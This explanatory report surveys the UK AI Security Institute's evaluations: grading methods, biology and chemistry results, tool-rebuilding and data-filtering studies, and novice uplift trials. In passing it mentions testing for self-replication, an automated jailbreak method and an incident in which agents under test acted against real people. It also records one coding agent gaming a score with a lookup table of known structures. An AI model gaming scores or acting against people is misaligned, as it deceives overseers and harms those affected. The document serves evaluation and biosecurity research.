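# What the UK AI Security Institute has found: its main published results and how they were used

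## What the institute is, what it tests and how it publishes

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, usually with the cooperation of the companies that build them, to learn what the models can do that might be dangerous and how well the companies have protected them against misuse. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and older documents use that name.

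### Origin and status

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it kept the Taskforce's researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that when he arrived in June 2023, the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

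*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the UK government's case for a state body. Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

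The same paper set limits that still apply. The institute is not a regulator and takes no part in decisions to release models. It also depends on companies for access. The leading developers had promised the Taskforce early use of their systems, and the government hoped they would extend the promise to its successor, the institute. Three years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. A developer that disliked the tests could stop supplying models before release, though the institute could still test them once they were on sale.

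Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

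That was true of most of the testing, but the new remit dropped a kind of bias that the founding paper had listed among the institute's concerns. A year earlier, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published an experiment on it, in which a language model gave careers advice to imaginary teenagers. The model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually recommended becoming a historian. Research on persuasion and on how people use AI continued.

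In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Most of the institute's publications predate the move and list it under the old department.

### What the institute tests

The institute nearly always tests large language models, programs that have learned from vast quantities of text to produce text. It cannot test every model, so it looks for frontier models, those likely to match or beat the best so far, and uses the amount of computing power used to train them as a rough guide. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

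The institute tests whether a model can help with cyber-attacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, and whether it can carry out software work and AI research without a human. It also tests for abilities that would help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. Other tests examine how hard it is to get past the developer's protections and how the model affects the people who use it.

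Some of these questions concern a model that only gives answers, and others concern an agent, which is a model that carries out many steps towards a goal. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. In the institute's first published tests, the scaffold let the model use a command line, edit files and run Python code. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model can do noticeably better with a better scaffold.

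Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running a second program that watches conversations and blocks dangerous answers. The institute attacks these safeguards to find out how strong they are, but prefers to test a model's capabilities without them. In the October 2024 post, its researchers asked developers for a version of each model without the training to refuse, and for the ability to turn off the other protections. The tests in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for example, ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Such a result describes what a model could do for someone who had got round the protections, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from it.

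The institute's word for a structured test of either sort is an evaluation. The founding paper defined the term with some care: an evaluation is a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, and it is not a pass/fail test or a condition of release. The AI Security Institute described four methods:

- sets of questions and tasks that a computer can mark
- tasks for agents, often security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text
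- "red teaming", in which specialists spend time with a model and probe it by hand
- uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search

The institute chooses which method to use first largely by the resources each one takes. In 2024 it planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, and move on to one or two weeks of partly manual work if those showed a worrying jump in ability. It would do several weeks of full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, only if the concern remained. The institute called this plan a work in progress, and one of its open questions was how often a less intensive test misses something a more intensive one would have caught.

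A model's raw score means little without a human comparison, so the institute compares it with an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same questions. For its first chemistry and biology tests, the institute recruited people with doctorates or relevant work experience, let them search the web and gave them up to an hour for each question. Different people, a shorter time limit or a weaker incentive to try hard would have changed the baseline, and therefore affected any claim that a model had outperformed the experts.

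Many of the questions need free-text answers, and there are far too many for people to mark. The institute uses an automated grader, a second AI model that marks answers against a guide written by specialists. Its researchers compare the grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. The grader can still be wrong, which adds marking errors to any errors in the answers.

With all of these methods, testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. A better prompt, extra training or a few more tools might turn a failure into a success. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. Its capability scores are therefore best read as lower limits, unless researchers tune their prompts and tools on the same tasks that they later use for the test, which makes the score too high.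 They guard against this by keeping the two sets of tasks separate.

### How the institute publishes

The AI Security Institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. The post reported tests run that April on five language models already in public use, which the institute labelled Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. By then the institute had also tested at least one model before release, but had not published the results. The post covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, agents, and safeguards, though the safeguards results cover only four of the five models and the agent results only three.

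Reports on single models name the model. The first two, in late 2024, covered a Claude model from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI, which the institute and its American counterpart tested together before release. The institute's index of its posts lists none about a named model for almost a year after that. Such posts then become common, with several in 2026, mostly about cyber-attacks.

Research papers are a third kind of publication. They introduce a test or a method of attack, or report an experiment with human participants, and some have appeared in scientific journals. The institute also releases free software, most importantly Inspect, which it uses to run its evaluations.

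The AI Security Institute's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It pools two years of testing on more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Unless otherwise stated in a caption, each model attempted each task ten times. Many of the charts plot the highest score that any model had reached by a given date. These lines never fall, because a new model that scores below the record doesn't change them. A typical model of the same date may have scored well below the line.

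The main publications up to December 2026, most of them dated in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, are these:

- 20 May 2024: the post on five anonymised models.
- 19 November 2024: the joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 18 December 2024: the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1.
- April or May 2025: RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself.
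- 30 September 2025: a study of how people use chatbots for political information.
- 4 December 2025: an experiment on political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, the institute's first paper in the journal *Science*, as its then director noted (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).
- Mid-December 2025: the Frontier AI Trends Report.
- 17 February 2026: Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method of getting past the strongest safeguards.
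- April 2026: the evaluation of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
- Between late July and late September 2026: a report on an incident in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations, with a further analysis on 23 October.
- 30 November 2026: *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's two directors.
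- 1 December 2026: the report on two OpenAI models in Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

Two choices about what to leave out affect almost everything on this list. The first is that the pooled publications do not name the models tested. The AI Security Institute said it wanted to show broad trends, not compare particular models or developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose model Purple was, or whether a given point on a 2025 chart represents a model from OpenAI, Google or another developer. The reports on single models fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. As of late October 2026, none of that year's entries in the index announces chemistry or biology results for a named general-purpose model, so the anonymous charts provide much of the evidence on that subject.

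The second choice is to withhold the details of high-risk tasks. In the Trends Report, the institute explained that a full description of a test on dangerous biology might itself help someone to do harm. A developer who knew the questions could also prepare a model for them, and in its policy of February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Even without bad intent, published questions tend to end up in the training text of later models. For the May 2024 tests, the institute wrote ten security puzzles of its own to be certain no model had seen them. I think most readers will agree that these are good reasons, but withholding the details leaves outside researchers unable to rerun the most sensitive tests.

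In the May 2024 post, the institute wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". The tests cover selected risks, and people may use a model in ways that no tester thought of. A model that fails a set of tasks might pass with a better scaffold or more attempts. Correct answers to hard biology questions also don't show that a model would help someone do laboratory work.

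## Chemistry and biology questions marked against human experts

Most of the institute's published figures on chemistry and biology come from written tests, in which a model and a group of scientists answer the same questions. In April 2024 most of the models did about as well as the scientists. By late 2025 the best models were well ahead of the scientists on several kinds of question. The institute was also marking longer pieces of work by then, such as full instructions for an experiment.

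### The first question set

For the April 2024 tests, specialists wrote more than 600 questions, which the AI Security Institute kept private. Basic biology questions had answers in textbooks. Advanced biology and advanced chemistry questions required knowledge from particular research papers or laboratory experience. A fourth group asked how to automate biology, for example with laboratory robots, or outsource it.

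Some questions were written as if by a novice looking for information, and others as if by an expert trying to work faster. A novice question could be difficult because it contained a misconception that the model had to notice before it could answer properly. An expert question might be full of jargon or concern a very narrow subject.

Models and experts wrote their answers out in full. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a guide the institute published in September 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen preferred this format to multiple choice because it matches how people use chatbots and because multiple choice lets a model reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. They also warned that question writers often drift towards exam questions rather than questions that someone with a real problem would ask.

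Each model answered every question five times, and the institute averaged the marks because the quality of a model's answers to the same question can vary. For the human baseline, two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question in advanced chemistry and automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered some of the questions. With so few experts, a different panel could have noticeably changed the baseline.

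Payment can also affect the human score. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that paying a flat fee per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, led some people to type a short wrong answer to a hard question and move on. This lowers the human score and makes the models look better by comparison. To address this, the institute worked with people it already knew and, for large experiments, asked colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

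Overall, most of the five anonymised models performed about as well as the experts. The exceptions were Yellow, which gave incomplete or only partly correct answers more often than the experts did, and Green, which was weaker by a marginal but statistically significant amount. Results also varied within the areas. Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for new ideas, while some models, when asked for code to run a laboratory robot, used functions that do not exist.

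### How the institute checked its automated graders

An automated grader marked the answers, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published a template of its instructions. The grader reads the question, the guide and the answer, whose author the instructions describe as a scientist. The grader reasons step by step and then chooses one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. It must treat the guide as complete and may not use outside knowledge to mark an answer correct. A correct answer that the guide's author did not foresee can therefore lose marks.

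The "no answer" grade covers refusals. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend calculating the share of correct answers both among all questions and among only those the model attempted. Otherwise a model that often refuses questions it could answer correctly looks the same as one that can't answer them.

In 2024, the institute compared the grader with human markers on answers it had not used to tune the grader. The grader marked as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that the human markers judged incorrect, so such errors were unlikely to have inflated the scores. It was much worse at deciding what counted as partially correct.

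The institute measured this disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The institute reported a kappa of 0.52 between the grader and human markers, and 0.8 between the humans themselves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, for example, these figures would mean that the grader agreed with human markers on 76% of answers and the humans agreed with each other on 90%.

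This matters most for Yellow, because its shortfall was mostly in partial answers, the category the grader handled worst. A grader that was consistently harsher on Yellow's way of writing could make it look worse than the experts across hundreds of answers, whereas random marking errors would not.

The institute kept tuning the grader, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen later reported agreement between 0.75 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha. This related measure suits graded marks because it can treat a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. The two scales differ, so it is hard to tell from the figures how much the grader improved. Most of the improvement came from giving the grader better instructions, with worked examples and room to reason. Marking each answer several times and taking the most common mark helped less.

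The institute also checked for favouritism by comparing how many answers from each source the grader and the human experts marked correct. It found no sign that graders favoured their own output. It argued that an unreliable but unbiased grader can still support a fair comparison between models and people. That is reasonable for an average over hundreds of questions, but less so for a handful on one topic.

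A grader that marks a weak model's answers accurately may still fail on a stronger model's. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts at the AI Security Institute therefore typically mark 50 of its answers from each question set by hand. In December 2025 the institute still described checking its graders as a significant focus of its work.

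### The 2025 results

For its Frontier AI Trends Report, the institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions covered experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These experts held doctorates or had equivalent professional experience, which the institute interpreted broadly enough to include four or more years in biosecurity policy.

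The institute reported the models' results relative to these baselines, and its main finding was that models now exceeded the experts' scores by up to 60%. On a baseline of 38%, that means the best model earned about 61% of the marks (0.38 × 1.6), 23 percentage points more than the experts. In 2022 models had scored about 40% below the baseline, or roughly 23% of the marks. A model first outscored the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. The chemistry results lagged behind those in biology but were catching up quickly.

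Some of the questions tested troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. The most advanced systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44% in biology, which is a little under 84%. A model first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model the institute tested could do so.

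Relative figures like this depend heavily on the baseline. The same 84% would be about 120% above the chemistry experts' 38%. The troubleshooting questions are also a subset of the larger sets, so the two biology results are not separate evidence. If one model achieved both top scores, it must have scored below 61% on the remaining biology questions.

The human experts scored low because the institute made the questions difficult on purpose, and because the questions cover more subjects than one scientist usually works in. A model that beats the average expert across the whole set hasn't necessarily beaten the specialist in each question's subject, but it may still be useful to someone who has no specialist to ask.

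These figures cover models released up to October 2025. More recent results come from outside the institute. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

### Laboratory protocols, photographs and plasmids

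Short questions test a model's knowledge more than its ability to combine that knowledge. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) sets out a method for marking longer scientific work. The institute has used such tasks to test whether a model can write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work.

Two grading models jointly give each protocol a mark from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and could not work. This is stricter than averaging the marks for short answers, because a single omission can make an otherwise excellent protocol fail, as it would in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute also had people carry out selected protocols in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were meaningful. The results support the scale but do not show how often protocols marked above 5 would succeed.

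Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They can write one in seconds, compared with several hours for a human expert, and adapt it to the reader's level of knowledge.

Someone following a protocol may not know how to describe what has gone wrong, but can photograph it. The institute therefore wrote questions that paired an image with the kind of text a novice might send, for instance about contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions, and each model attempted each task 20 times. Until shortly before the report, models had given far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models outperformed the experts for the first time.

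Models did less well at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Plasmids are designed on a computer, and the institute gave the models web search and bioinformatics software. A model has to identify the right pieces of DNA, fetch their sequences from online databases, join them correctly and save the result in the right format. By 2025, models could fetch sequences from general instructions alone, without the database references that the institute supplied in an easier version of the fetching task. They still struggled to complete a whole design, and sometimes put the sequences in the wrong order.

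The institute nevertheless suggested that AI help might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days. This is a judgement about a person working with a model, and the scores for fetching sequences do not measure time saved.

Later work by others suggests that agents have become better at the separate steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared frontier models with biologists who had doctorates, at least a year's experience in molecular biology and two years' experience of coding. The models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. SecureBio also tested a selection of separate tasks, so its scores do not directly answer the institute's question about the whole design.

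### What written tests cannot show about laboratory work

All of these tests produce only text or a computer file. A person in a laboratory also has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and judge whether a step has worked, and much of this skill comes only with practice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that even when a model's instructions are as good as an expert's, it may take further evidence to show that the instructions help people do the real task. They thought a full assessment should always combine question sets with longer tasks, controlled trials or both.

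Test questions also differ from requests for help. The institute's question writers revise each question until it contains enough information for a clear answer. A novice with a failed experiment may leave out the detail that matters or ask about the wrong step, and is poorly placed to notice when a model's answer is wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, even though the best models that year were far ahead of experts on the institute's questions.

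The way the institute prepares a model for the test widens this gap. Researchers tune the prompts and tools for each model to estimate roughly the most that a highly skilled user could get out of it. Ideally, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would have repeated the exercise for each type of user, with only the techniques available to that user, but they did it once. A beginner using an ordinary chatbot would probably get worse answers, and the chatbot might refuse to answer.

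### Rebuilding biological AI tools

On 26 October 2026 the institute published two studies of biological AI tools, a different kind of model that learns mainly from biological data. Scientists use these tools for jobs such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a molecule, but some could also help people do harm. One response is managed access, in which a developer decides who may use a tool. The non-profit NTI, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommends tiers of access based on a tool's risk. But the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that such controls may fail if someone can reconstruct a tool from what its developer has published.

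*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the institute and SecureBio, asked coding agents to do this for three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence to fit a given structure, and RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures. Anyone can download the code for both. The third tool designs molecules. Its developers have described it in a paper but have not released the code, and *ReproBAIT* withholds its name for commercial reasons.

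Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet connection. The researchers supplied training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper, and let the agent choose its own design. Four models made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts. The results don't include Claude Fable 5 because it refused the task.

The measure of success was how well the agent's tool scored as a percentage of the original tool's score. These are the averages for agents that had the full paper:

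| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source molecule designer | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6%* | 0.0% | 18.2% |

*GPT-5.6 Sol returned known structures and did not build the tool.

An agent can get a figure above 100% without building a better tool than the original developers did, because it worked towards one score while they had wider aims. For the molecule designer, that score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules. All four agents did almost perfectly on it, but valid molecules are not necessarily useful.

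GPT-5.6 Sol failed to reproduce RFdiffusion3 despite its score, because it submitted a lookup table. Between 86% and 98% of its protein structures were near-identical to entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its proteins lacked a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the 100 proteins from the original tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, even though they tested only one of its functions. The 12-hour limit may partly explain these results, because the original developers' training code scored zero when they ran it for the same time.

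The ProteinMPNN results are also hard to interpret because its paper and code have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. Another AI model read the records of the attempts and flagged possible signs of recall in 17 of 24 for ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool, but exact overlap with the original code was low. The researchers regarded this as moderate evidence of memorisation and could not say how much it had helped.

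The closed-source tool is therefore the fairest test of whether withholding code works, but it was also the simplest of the three and had the easiest score to match. Still, the study shows that keeping a fairly simple tool's code secret may not stop others from reproducing one of its functions when the paper is public and suitable training data is available. An attempt cost about $13 on average for the molecule designer and $31 for RFdiffusion3, so a determined imitator could afford many.

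### Filtering the training data

Managed access does not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers can instead leave risky material out of the training data. According to the institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify releasing a model openly. In December 2025, the institute still considered it unclear how targeted and effective filtering could be.

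Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each size, they trained one version on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

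Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

An earlier study co-written by the institute was more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology material from the training data of text models and found that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). The two results differ less than they seem to, because Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the earlier study would also cost under $100 for someone with a suitable dataset. Filtering held up far better than other protections for open-weight models, but those protections were extremely weak by the same measure.

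Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single family of models. They measured how well the models made predictions about viral proteins, not how much harm someone could do with the models. Their cost estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. Both October studies assume that the person trying to get round the protection already has suitable data, and both teams suggest looking at controls on access to it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that most of the relevant data for protein models is already public.

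## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, then compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average in skill, patience and other traits, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

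An AI model's test score cannot show whether the model helps novices do laboratory work. It does not measure the questions users would ask, their practical skill, or what they could do without AI. Novices already have search engines, textbooks and videos, and the internet-only group shows how much they can do with those.

### The institute's result on writing protocols

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report of December 2025 gave one figure for how much AI helps novices in biology. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using the internet alone. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, which excludes 1, the value for no effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

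Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so they differ from the probability of success. Suppose that 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives 0.52, which converts back to a success rate of about 34% with AI (0.52 / 1.52), a little over three times as high. The ends of the confidence interval would put that rate at 24% and 47%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean a rate of 82% with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

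Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* stated that AI made success "almost five times more likely". That is roughly right only if very few people in the internet group succeeded. The institute did not publish that group's success rate, so readers cannot work out how much more likely success was.

The institute also didn't publish the number of participants, but the width of the interval allows a rough guess. If this is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group must have produced at least about 130 protocols, though one person may have written several. The Trends Report doesn't say how the institute assigned people to the groups.

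### The institute's laboratory studies

Someone with a good written protocol still has to do all the practical work. The AI Security Institute published only two sentences on this work, both about internal studies. It reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that people who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, chemicals or living cells.)

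The first claim includes no success rate for novices who had only the internet, so it shows that novices could do the tasks with AI, but not that AI made them more likely to succeed.

The second is a correlation, because people chose how much to use the model. A persistent person may send more messages and also repeat a failed experiment until it works, and so would have done well without the model. Success can also lead to more use, since someone who reaches the later steps has more to ask about. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how much people use the model, for instance by giving a random half of the AI group extra training and encouragement.

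The institute said in the Trends Report that it aimed to release more of this work. As of late October 2026, the index of posts on the AISI website listed no full account of either the protocol study or the laboratory studies. More detail is available about a cybersecurity trial the institute commissioned. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes this randomised trial, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges.

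### The Active Site trial

The best public evidence for laboratory biology comes from Active Site, an American research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

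The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

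The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus as a stand-in. Three of them formed the core: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA into a plasmid (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Before the trial began, the researchers had registered completion of all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

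| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Accurate use of a pipette | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without, fewer than almost everyone had expected. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't show that AI made no difference.

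The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as it did for the institute's protocol writers, about 25% of the AI group would have completed them, or 19 people instead of four. The top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to about 17%, roughly the rate implied by the bottom of the institute's interval. The two studies set different tasks and may have used different models, but the benefit in writing protocols probably did not carry over in full to laboratory work.

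The trial found signs of a smaller benefit. A larger share of the AI group grew cells, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059, against a cut-off of 0.05), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

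After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or could have more than doubled the likelihood of success.

These results also bear on the institute's two claims. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells and five members completed all the core tasks, so novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks without AI. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used AI and whether they succeeded in growing cells. Their estimate was in the same direction as the institute's finding, but too uncertain to confirm or contradict it.

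A much smaller trial gave a more favourable result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed the work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, chance alone would put the AI group at least that far ahead about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The researchers described the trial as a pilot and did not claim to have measured the size of the effect.

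### Why laboratory results fell short of the test scores

By mid-2025 the best models were outscoring experts on the institute's questions about failed experiments, yet people with models of the same period did little better in the laboratory than people without them. Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks, but the gap was too large to be explained by chance.

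One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it requires careful handling and a trained eye. Of the core tasks, however, it was the one novices did best at and the one where AI seemed to help most.

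The AI group's worst core task was cloning, which begins with a problem that people can solve without doing lab work. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces at once, and only 33 used the right ones in their final attempt. Four of those 33 chose an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

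Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 failed with a workable one. The unworkable plans are the most persuasive explanation of the cloning result, because the error appears in the records before manual skill could matter. Better advice might not have brought everyone up to the 41% success rate of those with a workable plan, because people who planned well, or who noticed that the model was wrong, may also have been better in the laboratory.

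Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, a new trial might find a larger benefit. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a test of complete cloning plans, found that frontier models could do many of the separate steps but could not reliably combine them into a working plan. Failed plans usually looked convincing, with mistakes that only someone who already knew the work would notice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that called for tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. Both tested models without a human user, so they show what advice a novice might get but not what the novice would do with it.

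Poor use of the models may also have mattered. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so people were rejecting good answers or failing to get them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though one might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. But the number of photographs people uploaded did not predict success in growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

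People disagree about how reassuring these findings are. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. Most participants in both groups of the Active Site trial learned to use a pipette accurately and to grow cells, which supports their argument on one point. But only nine of the 153 completed all three core tasks, and the trial left out two further obstacles, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

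The next step would be to repeat the trial with current models, but trials are slow. A co-author of the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, put the study's cost at $1.9 million and its preparation at more than a year's work for four people. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposed running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each model reliably predict what people can do with it.

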